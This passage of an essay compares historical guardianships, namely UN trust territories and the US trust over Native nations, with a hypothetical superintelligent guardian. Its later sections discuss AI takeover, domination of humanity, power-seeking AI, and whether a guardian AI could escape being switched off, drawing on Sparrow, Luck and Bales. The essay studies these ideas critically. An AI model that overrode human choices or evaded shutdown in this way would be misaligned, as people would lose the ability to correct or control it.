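| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, for itself, Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Joined Papua to form Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
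| Pacific Islands | United States | Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Northern Marianas, 1990; Palau, 1994 |

The Northern Mariana Islands remained with their guardian, the United States, as a commonwealth. The United Nations' description of all eleven trust territories as having become independent or voluntarily joined a neighbouring state is therefore not quite right. The Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month after Palau's independence, according to UNCW's *Trusteeship Council*.

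Supervision may not explain this record, because colonies without it became independent too. According to the United Nations, there were 72 dependent territories besides the eleven trust territories when the UN began, and more than 80 former colonies have since become independent. The League of Nations did give supervision some credit in its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), which praised the League's Mandates Commission and recalled its role in helping Iraq to independence.

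Trusteeship seems to have made little difference to when territories became independent. Togo and Cameroon became independent in 1960, the same year as most of France's ordinary colonies in Africa. The Belgian Congo, an ordinary colony, became independent two years before Ruanda-Urundi, a trust territory. Papua was an Australian possession and New Guinea a trust territory, but they became independent on the same day as one country. Tanganyika, also a trust territory, became independent less than a year before Uganda and two years before Kenya. These comparisons may understate the effect of supervision, since freeing a trust territory made it harder to refuse independence to the colony next door. Italian Somaliland is the best evidence that supervision hastened independence, because the UN limited Italy's trusteeship to ten years from the start.

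Local movements explain more about why territories became independent. In 1954 a UN supervisory mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, which Britain, its guardian, thought too soon. The people of Tanganyika wanted self-government far sooner than either. Julius Nyerere's party then organised across the country and won elections, and Tanganyika was independent by the end of 1961. The UN also helped Nyerere by giving him a hearing in New York in 1955, which the League had denied to petitioners.

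Rival powers also mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union both criticised European empires and competed for the support of new states. By contrast, the United States held the last trust territory to be dissolved, the Pacific Islands. This was a "strategic" trusteeship under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The case fits the pattern of stronger guardians keeping their wards longer, but one case cannot prove it, and the islands' small, scattered population and dependence on American money may also have delayed the end of the trusteeship.

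Keeping control of these territories also became expensive for the guardians. Britain faced a costly revolt in Iraq in 1920 and ended that mandate in 1932, keeping air bases there by treaty. South Africa had to pay for its war in Namibia. Local movements and rival powers created much of this expense, so it is partly how they succeeded rather than a separate explanation. Expense explains Nauru's independence less well, because its few thousand people could not have made Australian rule very costly. But by 1968 dozens of colonies had become independent, and refusing Nauru would have been hard to justify.

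Wardship over peoples ended when other powers were strong enough to pressure the guardian and the people were able to organise. A superintelligent guardian, by definition, would face no power that strong. If several superintelligences of similar strength existed, one might pressure another to free its wards, but none would then be a guardian of all humanity, and people could suffer in conflicts between them, as Angolans did.

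People under a superintelligent guardian might still be able to organise, at least while they could communicate without its help. But Tanganyika's movement could make British rule unworkable because Britain needed local workers and officials, and had to answer to its own voters for the cost of sending soldiers. A guardian that ran its own factories and robots could allow marches and petitions indefinitely and lose nothing by refusing the protesters' demands.

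## The United States as trustee for Native nations

Unlike South Africa, which had to answer to an international court for its rule over South West Africa, the United States answered only to its own courts as guardian of the Native nations inside its borders. The relationship had begun with treaties, in which the United States dealt with these nations as separate governments and promised many of them protection in exchange for land.

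### From treaty partners to wards

By 1830 the Cherokee had more than ten treaties with the United States, a constitution modelled partly on the American one, and their own courts and schools. Georgia wanted their land, and its legislature divided their territory among five counties, annulled Cherokee law, and stopped most Cherokees from testifying in cases involving white people. The Cherokee asked President Andrew Jackson for the protection their treaties promised, and he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

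The Cherokee then sued Georgia, claiming to be a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that they were not one, so the Court could not hear the case. Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations". In a passage reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 3 (Indians)*, he wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". He offered this only as a comparison. Nobody had tested whether the Cherokee could manage their own affairs, and their constitution suggested that they could.

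The following year, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. He added that a weaker nation does not give up self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. The federal government still forced most of the Cherokee to move west in 1838, and thousands died.

Later judges used Marshall's comparison to justify federal power over the tribes. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871 and began to govern them by statute. In 1885 it extended federal criminal law to murders of Indians by other Indians on reservations, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). The Court could not find the necessary power in the Constitution's clause on commerce with the tribes, so it inferred the power from their dependence. It called them "wards of the nation" and reasoned that their "weakness and helplessness"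 gave the government a duty to protect them, and therefore the power to govern them.

The Court acknowledged that the government's treatment of Native nations had largely caused this weakness. By that reasoning, a guardian can gain authority over a ward by harming her. If Ruth's brother emptied her savings account, no judge would treat her poverty as a reason to let him manage her house too.

### Allotment

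Congress applied much of this power to land. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government broke up land that tribes held in common, assigned plots to individuals, and opened much of the "surplus" to settlers. Many supporters thought of themselves as friends of the Indians and believed that owning a farm would make Native people independent, while others simply wanted the land.

A treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache made any sale of their common land invalid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to allot part of the reservation and sell the rest, including about 2.15 million acres of farming and grazing land, for $2 million. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. The agreement also promised land to the agent, but Congress removed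 that clause. The Interior Department later counted 639 men aged 21 or over from a payment roll, which meant the agreement was 23 signatures short. The tribes also complained that interpreters had told them the price was $2.50 an acre, when it was about a dollar.

Congress put the agreement into law in 1900 anyway, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. He lost in the Supreme Court in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe. It worried that requiring the tribe's consent might keep Congress from acting in an emergency, though it identified no emergency. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, refused to inquire into its motives, and called the sale "a mere change in the form of investment" of the wards' property. If the tribes had been harmed, the Court said, they could ask Congress for a remedy.

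Chancery had reasoned in 1722 that a guardian holds a trust and must therefore answer to a judge, but after *Lone Wolf* the tribes' guardian answered to none. The tribes' protests did have some effect. They had told Congress that the land suited cattle better than crops, and Congress set aside 480,000 acres for shared grazing.

Across the country, tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Settlers bought much of the lost land as surplus, and Native owners lost much of the rest after they received their plots. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which it could not be taxed or freely sold. From 1906, the Interior Department could lift this protection early from people it judged competent, and it sometimes did so without their asking. A judge's similar finding gave Ruth back control of her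 savings, but these findings made landowners liable for property tax, and many sold up or lost their land when they couldn't pay.

### Schools that the wards helped to pay for

Many treaties promised education. Between 1819 and 1969 the government ran or supported boarding schools that took Native children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known school, at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, said in 1892 that the task was to "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". He offered this as a kinder alternative to a general's remark that the only good Indian was a dead one. Pratt thought the children's culture was the problem, so evidence of what they or their parents wanted could hardly have changed his mind.

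The Interior Department published an investigation of the schools in two volumes, in 2022 and 2024. It identified at least 18,624 children who had entered them and documented 973 deaths. President Biden, who apologised for the schools in October 2024, said the real number of deaths was probably much higher. Between 1871 and 1969, Congress made more than $23.3 billion (in 2023 dollars) available for the schools and related policies.

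The Wichita and Affiliated Tribes' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) cites these findings to demand an accounting, because some of the money came from tribes' own trust funds and land sales. The department said in 2022 that it did not know how much. The complaint also alleges that the government withheld food rations from families who refused to give up their children.

McLaughlin (2025) writes in *Establishing a "Duty to Not Destroy"* that victims in the United States have had no legal recourse. She looks to Canada and New Zealand, where Indigenous people have sued for breach of fiduciary duty over the loss of their language and culture.

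### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage escaped some of the damage of allotment because they kept the minerals under their Oklahoma reservation in common ownership. After companies struck oil there, the owners of 2,229 shares, called headrights, split the royalties, which came to more than $30 million in 1923. In 1921 Congress required guardians for Osage adults whom the Interior Department had not certified as competent. In practice officials judged competence largely by ancestry, so adults with mostly Osage ancestors usually had guardians, while those with mostly white ancestors usually did not.

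County courts chose the guardians, mostly from among lawyers, ranchers and shopkeepers in nearby towns. In *Kagama*, the Supreme Court had justified federal power over tribes partly by observing that their white neighbours were often their "deadliest enemies", but thirty-five years later Congress put those neighbours in charge of Osage money. Some guardians bought goods and sold them to their wards at several times the price. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million before 1925.

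Headrights passed to heirs, so a white man who had married into an Osage family could gain even more from deaths than from overcharging. William Hale, a rancher, plotted to kill relatives of Mollie Burkhart, the Osage wife of his nephew Ernest, so that their headrights would pass to her. Her sister Anna was found shot in 1921, and a bomb killed another sister, Rita, in 1923. Federal investigators helped send Hale and Ernest Burkhart to prison, but many other suspicious Osage deaths never led to a trial. In 1925 Congress barred people without Native ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osage of half or more Native ancestry, which removed much of the motive for murder whether or not past killers were caught.

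### When a court will enforce the trust

Courts later enforced some limits on the government as trustee. In *Seminole Nation v. United States* (1942), the government had paid tribal officials treaty money that it owed to individual Seminoles, and the tribe said these officials were known to be corrupt. The Supreme Court held that knowingly paying corrupt officials would breach the trust, and that judges should hold the government to "the most exacting fiduciary standards". Four years later, Congress let tribes sue the government for money without first obtaining a special act.

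Two rulings about timber on the Quinault reservation in Washington State established what a tribe or landowner had to show to hold the government liable for mismanagement. Allotment owners complained that the government had managed their forests badly and sold the timber for too little. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the 1887 Act did not make the government responsible for managing timber. When the case returned in 1983, the owners relied on other statutes and regulations, which gave federal officials control over nearly every stage of the harvest. They won because that control gave the government a duty to them, as a state's control over a prisoner does.

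Allotment had also left the government with accounts it could not keep accurately. Suppose an allottee leaves her plot to four heirs, each of them leaves their share to four more, and those heirs do the same. The plot then has 64 owners. If a rancher pays $640 a year to graze cattle there, the government has to collect the rent, divide it into $10 shares and keep track of all 64 owners.

Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 because the government could not say what it had collected for hundreds of thousands of people or where the money had gone. A trial judge decided that a full accounting was impossible with the funds Congress provided. An appeals court reversed him in 2009, holding that a 1994 statute gave account holders a right to an accounting, as the Native news outlet ICT reported. The government settled that December for $3.4 billion, with $1.5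 billion for account holders and most of the rest for buying up small shares of land for the tribes. The payments replaced the accounting, so nobody found out how much the government had owed as trustee.

In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Supreme Court made the trust harder to enforce. The Navajo have a right to enough water for their reservation, because an 1868 treaty made it their permanent home. They wanted the government to assess how much water they needed and plan how to secure it. The Congressional Research Service's *"Reserved" but Not "Secured"* (2023) explains that the Court ruled against them by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the United States is "a sovereign, not a private trustee", so a tribe can enforce only duties that a treaty, statute or regulation expressly states. The treaty mentioned schools, seeds and clothing, but no duty to secure water.

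In his dissent, Justice Gorsuch thought the government must at least find out what water rights it was holding for the Navajo. Faucher (2025) argues that the majority exaggerated the tribe's request by suggesting that it might require pipelines. The dissent is more convincing. Judges are poorly placed to plan a water system, but a bank would have to tell a client what was in her trust fund even if the deed didn't mention a list.

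Other courts now look closely for specific words in the statutes. The judge in *Cherokee Nation v. USDOI* (2024) found the government's past accounts to the Cherokee inadequate, but held that the government had to account only as far as the statutes required. The Ute tribe could not make the government build new water infrastructure, but a 1906 Act did impose some trust duties towards the tribe, according to Justia's *U.S. Federal Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*.

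The Winnemucca Indian Colony in Nevada sued for $208 million over the diversion of water it already had. A federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuit, relying partly on the Navajo ruling (Navajo Times, *Nevada tribe seeks review of ruling built on Navajo Nation water case*). The tribe asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the Court asked for a response in May 2026 (Fed Circuit Blog, *Winnemucca Indian Colony v. United States*). In its brief, the Department of Justice argued that a tribe must identify a law that sets specific duties.

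The Interior Department has made a similar argument against the boarding school lawsuit, which it asked the court to dismiss in February 2026 (Owens, 2026, *Feds Look To Nix Tribes' $23B Boarding School Dispute*). The department acknowledged the abuses but argued that its general trust responsibility does not require an accounting (KGOU, 2026, *Interior Department fights to dismiss Oklahoma tribe's Indian boarding school lawsuit*). The tribes filed their amended complaint in June. They cannot easily do the accounting themselves, because the government controls many of the records, and its investigation drew on about 103 million pages.

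Three tribes and three Native students are also suing over staff cuts at the Bureau of Indian Education, which runs the government's present schools for Native students, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *Tribes and Students Sue Bureau of Indian Education Over Cuts to Staff and Services* (2026). Abourezk reports in *Tribes, students* (2026) that they also object to the restructuring of programmes that treaties require. The plaintiffs may have a better chance than the Navajo did, because Congress has written its responsibility for Indian education into statutes.

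### An exit the ward did not choose

In the 1950s Congress set out to end the trust for tribes it considered ready, a policy known as termination. The Menominee of Wisconsin seemed good candidates because they owned a large forest and a sawmill that paid for most of their services. In 1951 they had won $8.5 million from the government, which had breached its trust by mismanaging that forest. They needed Congress's approval to share out part of the money, and Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah made it clear that they would have to consent to termination first. The tribe had more than 3,000 members, and those at a meeting voted 169 to 5 to consent.

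The Menominee Termination Act became law in 1954 and took full effect in 1961. The reservation became a county with very few taxpayers, and the hospital closed. The company that now held the tribe's property sold lakeside plots to outsiders to raise money. Ada Deer and other Menominee campaigned against the policy, and Congress restored the tribe's status in 1973.

The United States, as guardian, itself decided that the Menominee were ready for termination, and it saved money as a result. The Menominee had good reason to resent federal supervision, but termination also took away federal services and the tax exemption on their land.

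### A duty between governments

Despite this record, many tribes and scholars defend the trust. Fletcher (2026), in *Restoring Inaawendewin to the Trust Relationship*, traces it to a "duty of protection" that the United States accepted in treaties and then largely ignored. On this view, tribes gave up land in exchange for protection, so the government is not entitled to keep the land and stop protecting them.

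A stronger party can owe this kind of duty to a weaker one that is capable of managing its own affairs. A small country with a defence treaty is not its ally's ward, and Marshall had said much the same in *Worcester*. A 1975 statute lets tribes take over federal programmes and their funding. When the Bureau of Indian Affairs resisted one Montana tribe's request to run its own policing, a federal judge ordered it to reconsider, according to Law360's *Montana Judge Orders BIA To Reconsider Tribe Policing Bid*.

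In the Navajo case, Justice Thomas questioned whether the trust has any sound legal basis. His doubt is more persuasive against *Kagama*, which inferred federal power over tribes from their weakness, than against a promise in a treaty. But even if the trust rests on treaties, the stronger government's own courts decide what that government promised.

The trust protected Native nations only when the United States accepted limits set by its own courts and promises. The government paid the Quinault landowners and the account holders in Cobell, although they could not have forced it to. The country's internal divisions made it more likely to accept such limits. Its judges did not work for the Interior Department, and American voters relied on the same courts to protect their own property.

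A superintelligent guardian might have no such divisions and no need for courts. The condition would then hold only if it treated its promises as binding, even in what it considered an emergency. People would have to obtain those promises before it gained decisive power, and the Navajo ruling is a reason to make them specific. But the negotiators of 1868 did not foresee how much water the Navajo would need in the twenty-first century, and nobody could list everything people might need from a superintelligence. They would have to trust it to fill the gaps in good faith, which is what the Supreme Court presumed of Congress in *Lone Wolf*.

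## Whether a kind guardian still takes away freedom

A superintelligent guardian might wrong people even if it wanted the best for them, never abused its power, and so deserved the presumption of good faith that Congress received in *Lone Wolf*. It might do so for any of three reasons, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose Ruth has recovered from her first stroke and runs her own life again. If her brother hides her cigarettes to protect her health, he interferes with a choice that is hers to make, which is paternalism. If the judge forgot to end the guardianship, her brother could still move her into a nursing home tomorrow. Even if he never considers it, Ruth is subject to a power she cannot check, which is domination. Political philosophers call it illegitimacy when a neighbour who is good with money starts choosing her investments without asking, because he has no right to be in charge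 of them, even if they do well.

Each of these wrongs can occur without the others. Ruth can buy more cigarettes, and she can stop the neighbour by phoning her bank.

### Interfering for someone's own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone against their will to benefit them. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares two accounts of what is wrong with it. The first is that the person loses the liberty to act as she wants. The second, which he defends, is that the paternalist substitutes his judgement for hers because he thinks his is better. The second account explains why a doctor who hides a bad prognosis to keep a patient cheerful is being paternalistic, although he hasn't stopped her from doing anything. It also explains why arguing with her is not paternalistic, since she still judges the argument for herself.

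Cholbi thinks paternalism is usually wrong, but that a large enough benefit can justify it. The more deeply the paternalist intrudes, the larger the benefit must be. A friend who wants you to spend less might insist that you not buy her a birthday present, or might disable the advertisements on your computer that tempt you to shop. Cholbi finds disabling the advertisements more objectionable.

On his account, paternalism is wrong partly because it treats the other person's judgement as inferior. A superintelligence would be correct that human judgement is inferior to its own, and Wikler's argument about enhanced people suggests that it could therefore take over. But Cholbi holds that respecting people requires some deference to their choices even when they reason imperfectly, and the English Act similarly protects unwise decisions.

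A superintelligence could also intrude much more deeply than any friend, by steering people's thinking without their noticing. Still, paternalism is the complaint a kind guardian could most easily avoid, by giving people its best advice and letting them ignore it.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Letting people ignore advice would be enough to keep them free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this kind of freedom negative liberty. *Digital Domination* (2025) recounts how a group of philosophers known as republicans (unrelated to the American party) came to think that negative liberty overlooks an important kind of unfreedom.

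Philip Pettit, the best-known of them, defined that kind of unfreedom in 1997. One person dominates another to the extent that:

1. they are able to interfere with the other person;
2. they can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

Power is "arbitrary" here if its holder can use it at will and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax inspector interferes with people but need not dominate them, because laws, courts and voters control what she does. A slave owner dominates his slaves even if he never gives an order. Pettit compares such slaves to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but could pull on the reins at any time.

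Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied this to a famous remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers had control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Much research on AI safety tries to make that luck more likely by ensuring that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough. His argument has roughly these steps:

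1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat their attempts to limit its power.
2. A friendly superintelligence would refrain from harming people only because it did not want to harm them.
3. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, whether or not anybody does.
4. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest how its holder uses it, and block it if they remain unconvinced.
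5. People could not block a superintelligence, however friendly it was.
6. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people, and would be their master.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real chance of creating a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

The fourth step tests whether people can contest decisions. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and carries out what they decide. This would satisfy half of the test. But people could not overthrow a superintelligence that stopped listening, whereas citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that does.

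Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", in which people who do not dominate each other can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow expects that people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and worrying about how it might react would make it harder for them to plan.

The eyeball test is the weaker of the two because it assumes that people understand their own position. A skilful guardian could put everybody at ease. People living under Tegmark's "protector god" might look everyone they met in the eye, because many of them would not know they had a master.

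The fourth step has a different problem, which is that no society fully passes it. If enough soldiers, police officers and neighbours agreed to lock Ruth up, no court could stop them, so her freedom also depends on what other people want. But they would have to recruit thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or warn her, while a superintelligence could lock her up without recruiting anyone. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, and a superintelligence would dominate Ruth to a far greater degree than her society does.

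### Luck's comparison with God

Some people would not mind being pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. More moderately, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence would be so bad.

He argues that if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, nobody needs to work out how likely an unfriendly one is. He compares the decision to build a superintelligence to the decision to board a plane. People fly despite the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without asking about the odds.

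Luck then applies Sparrow's argument to God, assuming only that God is at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence. Such a God could interfere in any human choice, and people could not overthrow God or face God as equals. God's goodness would not make them free, since Sparrow holds that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could. Anyone who rejects it must also reject one of the premises.

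He would give up the premise that people should want to be completely free. He describes two possible futures. In both, new technology makes humanity so decadent that people decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, their AI cannot act against human interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, their AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. The second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

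Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them when it is right to do so. An optimising guardian would not interfere with a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly, because the harm is too small to justify the loss of freedom, but it would stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some degree, because removing all of parents' unchecked power would deprive children of more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy.

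The parallel with God shows that the badness of domination could be outweighed. Sparrow partly accepts this, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But the parallel is a poor guide to whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Luck starts from a description of God that includes goodness, whereas AI developers would get whatever their training produced, which might be slightly wrong. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. If his argument succeeds, people still have to ask how likely a superintelligence is to turn out well.

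The comparison with parents gives Luck's argument little support, because children grow up and courts can remove a parent who abuses them. Luck agrees that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves. His case therefore rests mainly on the example of the aliens, which works only if nearly everyone has become corrupt. If enough decent people remained, they could stop the attack through institutions under shared human control, just as police officers stop murderers without dominating the public. An unchecked guardian is most useful when humanity as a whole has become untrustworthy, but the guardian itself would decide when that had happened.

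### Being right and being in charge

Even if the guardian interfered only when it was right to stop people, they could still ask what entitled it to enforce its judgement. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands because of the process that produced them. A government can have enormous power without having authority or legitimacy.

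Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best should rule. He replies to such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient may defer to a surgeon's knowledge, but the surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for its authority. He argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" views, which include many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, an atheist could reasonably doubt that he did, so the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing her.

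Estlund argues that democracy has authority because it is generally acceptable and tends to produce better decisions than chance. Fairness alone would not be enough, since tossing a coin is just as fair as voting. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner after a proper trial just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake.

Defenders of rule by the knowledgeable have replies. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that people have a right to competent rule, and that letting every adult vote violates it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every system that gives more power to people who know more.

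A superintelligence would make these replies stronger. If its bridges stood and its medicines worked, people could not reasonably doubt its skill in the way they can doubt the pope's access to God. They could still reasonably doubt that it valued the right things or told them the truth, and it would need to be trustworthy in both respects to be entitled to overrule them.

Joseph Raz gave expertise a larger role. On his "service conception", as Rost describes it, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Suppose Ruth takes the right dose of her medicines on 80 days out of 100 when she works it out herself, and on 98 when she follows her pharmacist's instructions. She already has reason to take the right dose, so the pharmacist has authority over her doses. She doesn't need to understand pharmacology, because she can judge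 him by his record. A superintelligence could similarly have authority over flood defences without winning an election.

This kind of authority covers only matters where following directives helps. A superintelligence might predict better than Ruth which man would make her happy, but part of the value of her marriage is that she chose her husband. Rost adds that Raz's account applies only where people can evaluate an authority's performance for themselves, which would be difficult with a superintelligence.

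*Authority and Expertise* raises a related problem. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for a person's own unreliability, so it must not expose her to very similar problems. If Ruth is too confused to work out her dose, she may also be too confused to tell a pharmacist from a salesman.

The most important limit is that an authority can be worth following without having the power to compel. Ruth's pharmacist helps her without being able to lock her in her flat. A superintelligence could give people everything Raz valued in an authority while only advising them.

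### Dahl's case against guardians

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) makes the same distinction with the old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He uses "guardianship" to mean rule by experts devoted to the general good, a political idea that goes back to Plato. He accepts guardians for children and for adults whom an independent process has found unable to look after themselves. But he denies that any adults are so much better qualified than the rest that they should have final authority over the government.

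Rost asks whether Dahl's objections depend on the limits of human guardians. Some do and some do not:

| Dahl's objection | Does it depend on the guardians being human? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has expert knowledge that settles how best to achieve agreed aims | Mostly. A superintelligence would know far more than any human expert |
| Power corrupts the people who hold it | Partly. A superintelligence would have no relatives to enrich, but more power would still help it achieve its goals |
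| Guardians who choose their own successors may turn into an oligarchy of birth | Mostly. A superintelligence need not die or have children |
| Rulers neglect the interests of people who have no vote | Partly. A superintelligence might understand everyone's interests, but nothing would force it to act on them |
| Governing requires ethical trade-offs that science cannot settle | Mostly not. Better predictions do not settle how much each aim matters |
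| Somebody must choose the first guardians and remove abusive ones | No. Removing a superintelligence would be harder |
| People cannot be morally responsible for decisions they do not control | No. This is about the people under the guardian |

The objection about trade-offs is the most open to dispute. One of Dahl's examples is a wilderness that people can preserve only by giving up jobs in mining and forestry. A superintelligence could forecast how many jobs and species would be lost under each plan. It might also know more about morality than people do, as Price and Vold hoped a machine could. But if several ways of balancing jobs against wilderness are morally acceptable, knowing more about morality will not settle which one to choose. The people who have to live with the decision then have a good claim to make it.

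Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is true, and the gap between a superintelligence and any human would be much greater. But this answers only Dahl's objections about competence and character. Dahl also argued that people should help choose the laws they live under and take responsibility for them, and a perfect ruler cannot do this on their behalf.

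### How much people would lose

A guardian with no right to rule could still leave people with most of what they care about. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks whether humans would lose power just because AI systems gained it. He distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to achieve things. One party can gain power to achieve things without taking it from anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more too. Even power over people need not disempower them, since a basketball coach may direct his players with their consent and for their benefit.

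According to Bales, AI could disempower humans in three ways. It could dominate them by holding illegitimate power over them, "incapacitate" them by leaving them unable to build good lives, or "disenfranchise" humanity by denying it any say in how civilisation develops. He thinks domination in Pettit's sense would plausibly follow if AI systems gained enough power, even if they never used it against people. Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are more likely if AI systems have goals so broad that they always seek more resources or control.

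Bales assumes that the AI systems do not care whether humans flourish, so his conclusions need some adjustment for a kind guardian. It would not knowingly leave people without food, homes or friends, but people could still be disenfranchised. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live very well on Earth, but they would have no influence over most of what happened.

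In one respect, a kind guardian would be worse for people's freedom than an indifferent one. Bales points out that an indifferent AI has a reason to control humans only if it wants their labour or fears their resistance. A sufficiently advanced AI might do neither, and might leave people alone if it also did not need their resources. A kind guardian would always have a reason to interfere, because people would go on smoking, fighting and building dangerous machines.

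### Built-in limits, rival guardians and protected choices

Designers might try to reduce domination by making a superintelligence unable to want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and questions whether a machine with it would be a genuine agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that decent people cannot bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

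Sparrow's other, more serious worry is that the machine's fixed idea of people's interests might differ from their own. A guardian built never to let a patient die would have forced dialysis on C, and nobody could have corrected it. In Pettit's terms, a limit reduces domination only if it gives people control, so an off switch they can actually use does more for their freedom than the guardian's unchangeable good character. Microsoft's shutdown rule is a limit of this kind. But if people could always switch a superintelligence off, it would not have decisive power over them, and so would not be a superintelligent guardian.

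Dividing power among several AI systems might help too. Bales suggests that systems concerned about human flourishing could set up institutions that limit how much power any of them has over people. If five guardians all had to agree before moving a town, they would move fewer towns. But the townspeople would be no freer under five guardians than under one, unless they could play the guardians off against each other. They would gain real control if the guardians needed their vote to settle a disagreement, or if one guardian would take their side against the others. Bales thinks humans might be able to form such alliances if no single AI had a decisive advantage.

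The guardian could also promise to stay out of certain parts of life, such as religion, family and medical treatment. Pettit's definition applies to particular choices, so people who could enforce this promise would be free in those matters, even if the guardian dominated them in others. If the guardian could withdraw its promise at any time, they would be more like a horse whose rider has loosened the reins but can still tighten them.

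Even a promise that people could not enforce would prevent a good deal of paternalism for as long as the guardian kept it. If the guardian announced its rules publicly and followed them for decades, people could also plan without constantly wondering how it would react, one of the burdens Sparrow describes.

A guardian's promise would make people free only if they also had some power that the guardian could not take back. If they could have that power over only a few decisions, the most valuable would be those about the limits of the guardian's authority, because people could use them to reclaim control over the others.

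## How wardship ends, and whether humans could leave it

The most important decision about the limits of a guardian's authority is when that authority ends. Ruth's first guardianship ended because a judge looked at how she was managing and discharged her brother. Several classic writers on guardianship doubted that guardians would let their wards become capable enough for the guardianship to end.

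### Guardians who keep people in childhood

Immanuel Kant's essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784) is built around *Unmündigkeit*, usually translated as "immaturity", which was the legal status of a person who needed a guardian to act for them. Kant applied the word to adults who could think for themselves but let a book, a pastor or a doctor do it for them. He blamed their laziness and cowardice, but he also blamed their guardians, who he said keep people in something like a baby walker and then show them how dangerous it is to walk alone. Kant thought the danger was small, since people would learn to walk after a few falls, but that a single fall scares most of them out of trying again.

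In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill accepted guardianship over whole peoples. He held that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it, but only until they can improve through free and equal discussion. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India. He left the rulers to judge when their subjects had reached that point, and India did not become independent until 1947.

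Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill gave a good reason to think that even an excellent despot would fail this test. He imagined a man of "superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings could develop under him. His subjects would have little reason to study public questions they could not influence. A despot who did everything well would therefore leave them less able to replace him, and by Mill's standard he would lose his excuse for ruling.

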